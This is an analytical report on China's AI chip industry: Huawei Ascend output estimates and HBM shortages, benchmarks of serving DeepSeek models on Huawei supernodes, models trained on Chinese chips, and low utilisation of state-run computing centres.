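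CXMT also has commercial reasons not to rush to expand HBM production. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM, and the prospectus for its stock market listing did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to use about 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they assume the government will press it to make more.

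Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks high for 2026. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* on 25 November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Huawei's Eric Xu did not expect large-scale supply of 950DT supernodes until the end of the year or early 2027. If every 950DT slipped into 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 1.2 million chips instead of 1.5 million.

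### Huawei's own memory

TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reports that Huawei says it has developed its own HBM for the Ascend 950, with HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. "In-house" describes the design and doesn't identify the manufacturer. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei developed the memory with CXMT, while Downing notes that Huawei ships it without naming a source. Epoch AI concludes that HiBL 1.0 is probably not true HBM, based on a purported photograph and the memory's low bandwidth.

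*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei researchers will present the next, more ambitious design, a custom memory with a 4,096-bit interface, at a conference in February 2027. The interface is twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard type. A wider interface moves more data at the same signal speed, so Huawei could get high bandwidth from slower memory dies.

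The design bonds five layers of whole wafers directly to one another, and China can still import much of the equipment for this. But a manufacturer that bonds whole wafers cannot remove the bad dies first. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work, only about a third of the five-layer stacks will have no bad dies.

Huawei's recent sales talks suggest that it does not expect the shortage to end soon. Peddie writes that in early December 2026 the company told prospective customers for the Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM. A large internet company may have memory in stock or contacts abroad, but a start-up probably has neither.

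Chinese chipmakers have raised prices amid a memory shortage. In September the indicated price of a 950DT card rose above 250,000 yuan ($37,000), 20 to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX also raised their prices. Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, according to Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026).

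### Why the production estimates disagree

| Source | Published | What it covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | June 2025 | China, 2025 | 200,000 AI chips | None given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Huawei, 2025 | 805,000 units | Stocks and output of dies and HBM |
| McGuire | December 2025 | Huawei, 2026 | 1 million or 2 million chips | Median and high scenarios |
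| Tim Fist, cited by Tobin | February 2026 | China, 2026 | 2% as many AI chips as foreign firms | None given |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Huawei, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Memory supply |
| Huxiu | September 2026 | China, 2026 | 2.6 million chips | SMIC's wafer capacity |

Some of the confusion comes from counting dies as chips. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so a million dies make at most half a million 910Cs. Huawei's internal projections for 2025 and 2026 add to the confusion because they included dies already in its inventory and its own guesses about yield, according to press reporting quoted by IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society. The projections describe what Huawei hoped to sell, which can be far more than its suppliers made that year.

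Patel and colleagues called the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark", and their own is about four times as high. Both could be right if the department counted only chips with Chinese-made dies. McGuire also attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025 to SemiAnalysis. That is hard to reconcile with the 805,000 in SemiAnalysis's September report, but it is close to the 250,000 to 300,000 chips that the report estimated Chinese HBM could support in 2026.

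The 2% estimate by Fist, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cannot be a simple count of all chips. If Huawei alone makes 1.5 million, foreign firms would have to make 75 million, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Fist may have adjusted for computing power. By that measure, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, and the share would be smaller if Google's, Amazon's and AMD's chips were included. Fist may also have counted only the chips that Chinese memory could support. He told Tobin that foreign companies would make 70 times as much memory, by capacity, as Chinese ones. He must have meant HBM alone, since CXMT has 10% of the world's DRAM revenue. Epoch AI similarly calculates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers.

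McGuire's forecast that the gap will grow from five times to seventeen compares individual chips. In McGuire's high scenario, the total computing power of Huawei's output is about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire considered that scenario very aggressive, but its figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 matches what Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI now estimate Huawei made. McGuire's median scenario therefore underestimated the number of chips, but doubling that number changed Huawei's share by only a few percentage points.

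Huxiu's figure is closer to Epoch AI's when only Huawei's share is counted. Huxiu attributes 43% of China's advanced capacity to Huawei, which would be about 1.1 million of the 2.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s, plus 910Cs that can use older dies from TSMC. The match may be partly coincidental, because Huxiu bases its estimate on the N+2 process and Huawei makes the 950 on N+3.

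Huxiu estimates demand of at least 4.2 million Chinese AI chips, which implies a shortfall of nearly 40%, but it does not explain the estimate. Demand also depends on price, and some buyers will have dropped out after prices rose in September. Customers need computing power and memory more than a particular number of chips. A million 950PRs would cut Huxiu's shortfall by more than half but would do much less for a company that wants to train a large model.

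### Checking the estimates against the machines

Huawei's own supernode count can also be checked against estimates of its chip production. If all 1,000 supernodes it reports were full-size CloudMatrix384s, they would hold 384,000 Ascend 910Cs, about two-fifths of the roughly 900,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply Huawei had made by September 2026. That is possible, and it would leave about half a million chips for ordinary servers and spares.

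Huawei's supernode deployments support the higher estimates of China's AI chip production over the lower ones. By September 2025 Huawei had deployed more than 300 supernodes, which would hold 115,000 chips if all were full size. That would be more than half of all the AI chips the Commerce Department expected China to make that year. This evidence is weaker if many customers bought smaller configurations.

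Production of the 950DT looks small beside Huawei's plans for it. The 320,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates would fill 39 full-size Atlas 950 supernodes. Huawei's proposed Atlas 950 SuperCluster needs 64 supernodes, or more than 520,000 chips, according to *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, from the investment newsletter Convequity. The two state carriers' autumn orders, for about 115,000 cards, would take more than a third of the year's supply if they are all for the 950DT, though China Telecom's contract runs to the end of 2027, which gives Huawei more time to deliver.

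According to official statistics, China added about 1,400 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in the year to June 2026. Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 870 EFLOPS. Other Chinese makers and imported chips must have supplied much of the rest, unless officials count capacity more generously.

### Whether more memory per chip means the shortage is easing

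Huawei's Atlas 960E supernode, due to go on sale in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, will have about 1,000 terabytes of HBM. That is nearly 250 gigabytes per chip, more than two and a half times as much as the current 950DT. But Huawei has asked buyers of the 960DT to supply their own memory, which suggests that memory may still be scarce.

The machines closer to delivery suggest the opposite. Huawei cut the 950DT's memory from the 144 gigabytes it first announced to 96, so it can make 50% more chips from the same supply of HBM. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total supply of Chinese HBM in 2026 at about 23,000 terabytes, enough for 23 Atlas 960Es.

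Huawei's memory stockpile cannot supply the new machines either. It is mostly HBM2E, which works in the older 910C but is too slow for the 950DT. The 910Cs that Huawei built in 2026 used up the old stock, and the 950DT and 960DT depend on new HBM that is made in China or smuggled in.

### Output to 2030

At first, domestic HBM will mostly replace the foreign stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, only slightly more than the 880,000 it expects Huawei to make in 2026 with HBM from all sources. Using slower memory or smuggled HBM would increase Huawei's output. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers, its output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

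Memory would be a smaller part of the problem by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9. In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese memory makers would start 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That would be at least thirteen times Huawei's 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

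Beijing could speed this up by ordering CXMT to move more wafers to HBM. CXMT would first need more stacking equipment. Every wafer it moved would also reduce the supply of ordinary memory for Chinese phones, computers and servers while DRAM is scarce worldwide.

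## Whether the clusters have trained and served leading models

Chinese clusters serve some of the country's leading AI models to large numbers of users. Some companies have also trained models of nearly 300 billion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, but there is no good public evidence that a top Chinese developer has trained its best model that way.

### How Huawei runs DeepSeek-R1

Two papers describe how Huawei's CloudMatrix384 supernode serves DeepSeek's models, and Huawei has a commercial interest in both. Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei and SiliconFlow, wrote one. Huawei's cloud division wrote the other, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), about a service it sells.

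Both systems can use one set of chips to read prompts and another to write answers. Reading is mostly arithmetic, while writing depends more on memory speed. If the same chips do both, a long prompt can delay the next word of other users' answers.

Zuo and colleagues used 256 Ascend 910C chips, 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. The 96 were divided into six groups of 16, and each prompt went to any free group. That group checked a shared memory pool for stored results from earlier in the conversation, processed whatever was new, produced the first token and passed its results to the chips that generated the answers.

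Each die in the writing chips holds one of DeepSeek-R1's experts per layer, while each die in the reading chips holds ten. A reading group processes about 262,000 tokens together, so each expert gets about 8,000 of them even on only 16 chips. The writing chips process far fewer tokens at a time, so they need the larger group to give each expert enough tokens.

The table compares the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800. SGLang is a widely used open-source program for serving models. TFLOPS here means trillions of operations per second at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

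| System | Tokens read per second per chip | Per TFLOPS | Tokens written per second per chip | Per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| SGLang on H100 | 6,288 | 3.18 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek's live service on H800 | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek's test on H800 | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

The Ascend chip did about 10% less work than the H100 at both stages, but 17 to 18% more for each unit of peak computing power. Huawei also gives a higher reading speed of 6,688 tokens a second, which assumes that work is spread perfectly evenly among the experts. DeepSeek's reading test on the H800 may also have had a nearly even spread, so Huawei's lower figure of 5,655 is better for comparisons with ordinary use.

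The Ascend 910C's advantage per unit of peak computing power is less impressive for writing tokens than for reading them, because writing speed depends largely on memory bandwidth. The 910C reads its memory at 3.2 terabytes a second and the H100 at 3.35, so the two should write at similar speeds even though the H100 has about a third more peak computing power. Per unit of bandwidth, the 910C wrote about 6% fewer tokens. The tests also differed in load, with SGLang serving 128 users per chip and Huawei 96, though both assumed that 70% of the model's guesses at an extra token would be right.

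The results do support Huawei's argument for a fast network. With the experts spread over 256 dies, sending tokens to them took 152 microseconds, compared with 194 on 256 H800s, and collecting their outputs took 149 microseconds, compared with 360. Splitting the work into two batches to hide communication delays sped up text generation by only 6 to 9%, whereas SGLang's developers reported a gain of 35% on H100s. The smaller gain is consistent with the supernode having less delay to hide.

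Serving each user faster greatly reduces a chip's total output. At just under 50 milliseconds a token, or about 20 tokens a second for each user, a chip generated 1,943 tokens a second. When Zuo and colleagues required less than 15 milliseconds a token, the chip could serve only 8 users at once instead of 96, and its output fell to 538 tokens a second.

The 910C cannot calculate in FP8, the format DeepSeek used, so Huawei converted the model to 8-bit whole numbers. Across 16 tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the converted model scored about the same as DeepSeek's own service. On a mathematics competition, for example, the converted model scored 79.0% and DeepSeek's service scored 78.1%.

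### Huawei's commercial service

Huawei Cloud has used its system to serve models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax. Its best result with DeepSeek was 2,400 tokens generated per second per chip, on 144 chips. Each chip served 120 users, and each round of calculation took 95 milliseconds. The model predicted one extra token per round, correctly about 90% of the time, so a round produced an average of 1.9 tokens per user and each token took 50 milliseconds.

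That is 24% more than Zuo and colleagues measured, but the test was easier. The answers were longer, but the prompts were half as long, so each conversation used less memory on average. Huawei had also processed all the prompts before the model began writing answers. If the guesses had been right only 70% of the time, as Zuo and colleagues assumed, output would have been about 2,150 tokens a second.

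Huawei also tried running the experts and attention on separate chips. The experts' work depends on the number of tokens, while attention takes longer as conversations grow. On a full supernode, 288 dies ran the experts and 480 ran attention. Output per chip was again 2,400 tokens a second, so the more complicated arrangement brought no gain in this test, though it might help with longer conversations.

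A more realistic example used 128 chips, a third of a supernode. Prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and answers 2,100. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and then received about 29 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but the paper does not report output per chip for this workload, so it does not show what the service costs to run.

Even with the fast network, moving tokens to and from experts took about 36% of the time in the 144-chip test, and the slowest transfers took several times as long as the average. At first, Huawei restarted the whole cluster when a chip failed. Later it could restart the reading and writing groups separately, and keep a writing group running with fewer chips.

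### DeepSeek's own service on the Ascend 950

The best evidence on serving comes from DeepSeek, because it is a customer rather than the chipmaker. On 1 December 2026 it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, along with two hours of operating data. The system already handles substantial user traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

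Tencent Technology's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* reports that V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and uses about 8 billion of them on each token it reads and 16 billion on each token it writes. Prompts in the two-hour sample averaged 98,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Half the users received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at 138 tokens a second.

DeepSeek compared the Ascend 950DT with a competing chip it did not name. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, concludes from the software's hardware requirements that the chip was probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200. The reading-speed figures come from Da G Kan Keji (2026), in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, and the writing-speed figures come from CFi's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026).

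| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Competing chip | Ascend as a share of competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt text read per card | 26,000 tokens a second | 78,000 tokens a second | 33% |
| Answers written per card | No figure given | No figure given | 42% |
| Speed for one user when few are waiting | 332 tokens a second | About 353 tokens a second | 94% |
| Revenue per card-hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 37% |

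A user of a lightly loaded system would hardly notice the difference, but the operator of a busy one needs two to three times as many Huawei cards. TMTPOST's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* puts the gap at 7% with 8 users and 64% with 256. It also puts the Ascend's peak computing power at 17.9% of its competitor's, so the chip does about twice as much work as its peak would suggest. Memory probably explains much of this, since the 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a GB200, and good software also helped.

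That software took months of work. In September DeepSeek published six components for the Ascend 950, each a counterpart to one it had written for Nvidia chips. By the end of November its attention software used 98.5% of the chip's available arithmetic capacity when reading prompts and 86.1% when writing answers. That leaves little to gain in the attention software, though analysts cited by CFi expect better software to raise output further. Few companies have engineers who can do such work, but others can now use DeepSeek's code. Tencent Technology notes that the published version mainly supports V4.1 Flash and leaves out some of the supporting systems DeepSeek uses, including the one that stores earlier results.

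That storage is important because DeepSeek had already processed 97.2% of the prompt text in the sample. This is common when AI agents repeatedly send the same long files and instructions. Bu writes in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that DeepSeek keeps agents' results for three days and chatbot users' for seven, in a storage system of about 100 petabytes. It charges 1 yuan per million tokens for new text and 0.02 yuan for stored text. Stored text therefore brings in only about two-fifths of the income from prompts, but it takes little computation.

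The revenue figures are estimates. Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) says that DeepSeek used its off-peak prices, which makes the figures conservative. But DeepSeek also assumed that the cards were 80% loaded, and the sample covers only one model on one type of machine. A service with shorter conversations and less repeated text would have different results.

Even so, 118 yuan an hour is far more than the roughly 13.6 yuan an hour it costs to buy and power a card. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that an Ascend 950 cluster in use 60% of the time would pay for itself in 11.4 months, seven months sooner than one with GB200s, according to Kuai Keji's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026). This is plausible, because if revenue falls in proportion to use, a card at 60% use would bring in about 65,000 yuan a month and cover the carriers' price of 570,000 yuan in about nine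 months, before running costs.

Huawei's advantage here depends on the high price of Nvidia chips in China. Bernstein says a GB200 costs three times as much there as in the United States. At the American price, the Nvidia cluster would pay for itself in about six months, roughly half as long as the Huawei cluster takes. The Ascend is a good investment only for a company that cannot buy Nvidia chips at normal prices.

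Da G Kan Keji reports that DeepSeek's models had led the weekly rankings of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, for six weeks. They processed 100 trillion tokens in one week, more than the other nine models in the top ten combined. But DeepSeek runs V4.1 Flash on Nvidia chips too, and has not published how much of its traffic each type of chip handles.

### Kimi K3 and supernodes of 64 chips

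Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about five times as many as V4.1 Flash. Analysts at Huatai Securities, cited by Lü, say Moonshot recommends running K3 on supernodes of at least 64 AI chips.

K3's memory requirement alone makes it reasonable to run the model on a supernode. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Eight Ascend 950DTs have less than 0.8 terabytes of memory and eight H200s have about 1.1, so neither set could hold K3 even at half a byte per parameter. A supernode of 64 950DTs has 6.1 terabytes, so K3 at one byte per parameter would leave more than half free for users' conversations.

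DeepSeek has reached a similar conclusion in practice. Bu reports that it reads prompts on ordinary eight-card servers and writes answers on supernodes of 64 to 128 cards. This supports both Huawei's claim that the largest models need more than eight closely linked chips and the view of the experts who told Liu that about 64 chips were enough for most inference. Neither company's practice justifies buying a supernode of thousands of chips for inference. Nvidia's 72-chip cabinet also meets Moonshot's recommendation.

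### Models trained on Chinese chips

Training a model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text, which takes most of the computing power. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and solve particular kinds of problems. A company can therefore say that it trained a model on Chinese chips when it used them only for post-training.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Chinese chips | Stages on Chinese chips |
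|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | GLM-Image, Zhipu | About 16 billion | Huawei | All, according to Zhipu |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, adapted by a team in Shenzhen | 1.6 trillion | 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training only |
| June 2026 | LongCat-2.0, Meituan | No figure given | 50,000 cards | All |
| October 2026 | Spark-X2.6, iFlytek | 293 billion, 30 billion used per token | 10,000 cards for serving | All, according to iFlytek |
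| November 2026 | Xing4.1-Preview, China Telecom | 285 billion, 17 billion used per token | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All |
| By December 2026 | Seed-OSS, ByteDance | No figure given | No figure given | Pre-training |

Tobin said Zhipu had built a model entirely with Huawei's chips and software, probably GLM-Image. GLM-Image generates pictures and is far smaller than a leading language model, so it is weak evidence that Zhipu could train its main GLM models the same way. Lü reports that Zhipu is building several clusters of about 10,000 cards, and that people in the industry think it is harder to keep such clusters stable and efficient than to obtain the cards.

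The Shenzhen project worked with the largest known model in the table but did the smallest share of its model's training. Researchers from several local institutes and Huawei adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. They used 1,000 chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. By the usual rule of 16 bytes per parameter, the job needed about 26 terabytes of memory, the capacity of at least 200 of those chips. It was therefore a real test of splitting a very large model among Chinese chips. The team did not repeat the pre-training, so JRJ goes too far in saying that the experiment shows Chinese chips can train top models.

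China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is the best-documented of the complete runs. In late November the company broadcast live data from more than 8,000 Ascend cards for three days as they trained a model. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the developers used Huawei's MindSpore software from pre-training through inference. China Telecom and Huawei also changed the model's design to suit the chip, which is relatively weak at calculations on simple lists of numbers. This change and better training software together made training 15 to 30% faster.

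In *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, Faisal (2026) calls Xing4.1 the largest openly available model trained entirely on Chinese technology. But Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE is more than twice as large, so the description can be right only if Huawei's models are excluded, and it may be wrong even then.

LongCat-2.0 could be more significant than either. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained it on 50,000 cards, about six times as many as China Telecom used. Chi and Xu do not name the chipmaker or give the model's size or training time, so outsiders cannot tell how well the cluster worked.

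Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing power* (2026) reports iFlytek's own assessment that its Spark-X2.6 model achieved breakthroughs in programming and agent tasks. The companies that have gone furthest with Chinese chips also have unusual reasons to avoid Nvidia. The US government has put iFlytek and Zhipu on a trade blacklist, and China Telecom is state-owned.

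None of these models was clearly among China's best on release. Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* on 17 June 2026 that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. The article covers a preview of LongCat-2.0, so Shen evidently did not count that model among the top ones. Xing4.1 and Spark-X2.6 came later but are much smaller than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

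### DeepSeek's attempts at training

DeepSeek's experience is the strongest evidence that training on Chinese chips is still difficult. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed people, that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower connections and weaker software.

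In the same year Huawei trained its Pangu models on thousands of Ascend chips. Both accounts can be true, because Huawei's researchers know the chips better than anyone, can have the underlying software changed, and can choose a model design that suits the hardware, while DeepSeek had its own design and a product to release. Huawei also helped with the Xing4.1 run, so a large model that another company trained without Huawei's engineers would be better evidence that the chips are ready for ordinary customers.

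In May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia for training. The following month, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

DeepSeek may soon try again. Zhao reports, citing several sources, that it plans to train its next large model on the next generation of Ascend chips, which are due from early 2027. DeepSeek's engineers now know Huawei's chips much better than they did in 2025, and some of the software they wrote for inference, such as the part that sends tokens to experts, is also useful for training. But training also involves calculating and exchanging corrections for weeks at a time, which a successful inference service does not test.

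### Speed, cost and larger models

A completed run proves that a cluster can hold the model, recover from failures and control numerical errors, but it does not show how many attempts failed first or how long the work took.

A rough calculation suggests that 8,192 chips were easily enough to train Xing4.1. If China Telecom trained it on 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a recent large model, the run needed about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Sun and colleagues measured about 135 trillion useful operations a second per 910C on a similar kind of model. At that speed, the run would take 16 days. At the speed Reflection achieved, about 2,400 Nvidia B300s could do it in the same time.

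The cost would be modest too. If each card costs 335,000 yuan, the most that China Mobile paid for Ascends up to August, and lasts five years, using 8,192 cards for 16 days would cost about 24 million yuan ($3.5 million), excluding electricity, staff and buildings. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments before the final run, and slower chips allow fewer experiments in the same time.

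A much larger model, using 100 billion parameters per token and trained on 50 trillion tokens, would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times as many. The same 8,192 chips would take more than 10 months to train it. A cluster of 50,000 could finish in about 51 days if each chip worked as efficiently as before, or about 71 days if there were one failure every 30,000 chip-hours and each restart took 10 minutes. Those 50,000 chips would be more than a tenth of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

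Developers already say that a lack of chips affects their models. On 6 December MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, scored the company's new M4 model only 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it, Chi and Xu report. MiniMax had redesigned the model to save computing power and, by its own account, made it 55 times as efficient as it was two months earlier. Yan promised a stronger version soon.

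## Whether the state-run centres are used

Customers use less than half the capacity of many computing centres owned by local governments. Meanwhile, the state telecom carriers sell computing power at a profit, and leading AI companies cannot get as much as they need. According to the best-known national figure, customers used 36.8% of the available chip time in 2025. But that figure covers only a small part of China's AI chips and does not separate state-run centres from private ones.

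### Full clusters and empty racks

On 19 July 2026 Moonshot AI stopped selling new consumer subscriptions to its Kimi service. Lü reports that requests had far exceeded the company's forecasts and were close to the limit of what its clusters could handle. Moonshot reserved its computing power for existing subscribers while it worked to add capacity. Some users had already had tasks suspended on the day it released its Kimi K3 model.

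There were signs of a shortage elsewhere too. ITHome's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿，是 2025 年 12 月的近 4 倍* (2026) reports monitoring by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which found that token use in China reached about 500 trillion a day in June 2026, nearly four times as much as in December 2025. The average price rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, presumably per million tokens. The average wait for the first token was 1.26 seconds in August, up from 0.78 seconds in 2025. However, once an answer began, it arrived twice as fast as the year before, so better models and longer prompts may explain part of the higher price and longer wait.

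In the same year, a computing park in western China had filled less than 20% of the racks in its new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made cards. Huxiu reports that the park, which it does not name, used less than half of its computing power over the year and lost tens of millions of yuan.

### Three measures of use

| Measure | National figure | What it counts | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 71.4% in June 2026 | Racks in use out of all racks | Industry ministry |
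| Card-hour use | 36.8% in 2025 | 1.4 billion card-hours used out of 3.8 billion supplied | CAICT |
| Chip utilisation | About 30% | How much of their computing power the chips deliver on average | Research institute of the server maker Inspur |

Rack occupancy is the highest of the three because it is the easiest to achieve. An official glossary of data-centre terms defines it as the number of racks in use divided by the total. A rack full of servers counts as in use even if the servers are mostly idle. The ministry's rack statistics also appear to include ordinary data centres, so 71.4% is a poor guide to AI centres.

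Card-hours are closer to what customers buy, but CAICT's total of 3.8 billion is surprisingly small. A card available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so the total is equivalent to only about 430,000 cards. Chinese buyers purchased more than 2.7 million AI cards in 2024 alone, according to market data in CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). Even if all 430,000 cards were Nvidia H200s, their combined peak would be about 430 EFLOPS. National capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

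CAICT may have counted only computing power on offer to outside customers. Its *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes the card-hour as a standard unit for trading computing power and says that a national trading platform has gathered more than 100 EFLOPS. If the 430,000 cards were mostly older ones with about 0.3 PFLOPS each, they would add up to about 130 EFLOPS, which is close to the platform's total. In that case, the 36.8% applies to part of the rental market and excludes the chips that Alibaba or ByteDance runs for itself. This is only an inference from the numbers, but the figure cannot cover the whole country, although Guo and others use it as if it did.

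The 30% figure is the hardest to interpret. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud, who also puts average chip utilisation below 30%, says in Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) that chips are loaded to about 50% of capacity on average and deliver about 60% of their rated performance when they run. Multiplying the two gives 30%. Huxiu's conclusion that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power are wasted is too harsh, because no centre could reach 100% by this measure. CAICT considers a training cluster fairly good if it does useful work at 40 to 50% of its peak arithmetic speed, and such a cluster may already have all its cards in use.

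The three percentages cover different centres, so multiplying them would not give a national rate of use. Percentages from a single centre can be multiplied. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) describes a western centre of about 1,000 cards that had filled less than half of its racks and used less than 30% of the capacity of the servers in them. Less than 15% of the planned capacity was therefore in use. The centre cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate. If it had 1,000 cards installed, that comes to at least 11 yuan for every card-hour used, compared with about 4 yuan at 80% use.

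Use of the centres has probably risen since 2025. National computing capacity grew by 37% in the first half of 2026, while token use nearly quadrupled. The two figures are not directly comparable, since much of the growth in token use may be repeated text that takes little computation. But a 2025 figure is weak evidence that the same share of chips was idle in late 2026.

### Which centres are idle

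Guo gives the most detailed breakdown, compiled from ministry, CAICT and industry data. A 2026 commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破*, adds that leading internet companies run their own clusters at full load.

| Type of centre | Reported use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 cards or more | Over 70% of racks, 25–40% of server capacity |
| About 1,000 cards, leading projects | 60–85% |
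| About 1,000 cards, most state-owned and western projects | 25–45% |
| Fewer than 500 cards | No figure given; most lose money |
| Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips | Close to full, with new capacity already booked |
| Lesser-known chip brands | Mostly idle |

Two of these rows seem to conflict. The largest clusters generally use Nvidia or Ascend chips, which are supposedly fully booked, yet the servers in those clusters are only 25 to 40% busy. Both can be true if customers rent cards by the month and leave them idle between jobs. The operator has then rented out every card and has no reason to worry about idle time, but other developers still cannot get those cards.

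State ownership alone does not explain idle capacity. China Telecom's revenue from AI computing rose by 95% in the first half of 2026, and the three state carriers make money overall. Local state-owned platforms and small private data-centre companies both own much of the idle capacity. The listed company Sinnet added 26,000 cabinets in 2025, a company record. It had filled only about 60% of its cabinets and lost 759 million yuan that year, according to Huxiu's July article. Parallel Technology, a specialist in renting out computing power, told reporters it used 90 to 95% of its capacity in 2025.

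The west is the only region with a larger share of China's AI computing capacity than of its demand, though western centres can serve eastern customers. Central China has 10.6% of capacity and 12% of demand, and the north-east has 0.9% of capacity and 3% of demand. The demand figures are market estimates.

Some local centres are busy. CAICT reports that one in Ningbo, an eastern port city, has used more than 80% of its capacity since it opened in January 2023. In Lichuan, a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei province, a centre passed 80% within three months of launching services based on DeepSeek's and iFlytek's models for tourism, schools, hospitals and local government. CAICT chose these as success stories, so they are not typical, but Lichuan's shows that a small inland centre can find users. For other centres, CAICT reports the number of customers instead. Wuhan's, for example,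 has attracted more than 400 companies, but most of its chips would still be idle if each company ran only a few short jobs.

Guo contrasts China's 36.8% with data centres in North America, where only about 1% of space is expected to be vacant. The actual gap is smaller, because the North American figure measures only unrented space. Rack occupancy is the closer Chinese equivalent, and about 29% of racks are empty. North American customers may also leave rented chips idle.

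### Ulanqab's planned and running capacity

Huxiu puts the capacity of data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, at 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 and 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026, but the later figure includes centres that are only planned. The more than tenfold expansion it describes therefore reflects how much companies intend to build rather than how much capacity the city has added.

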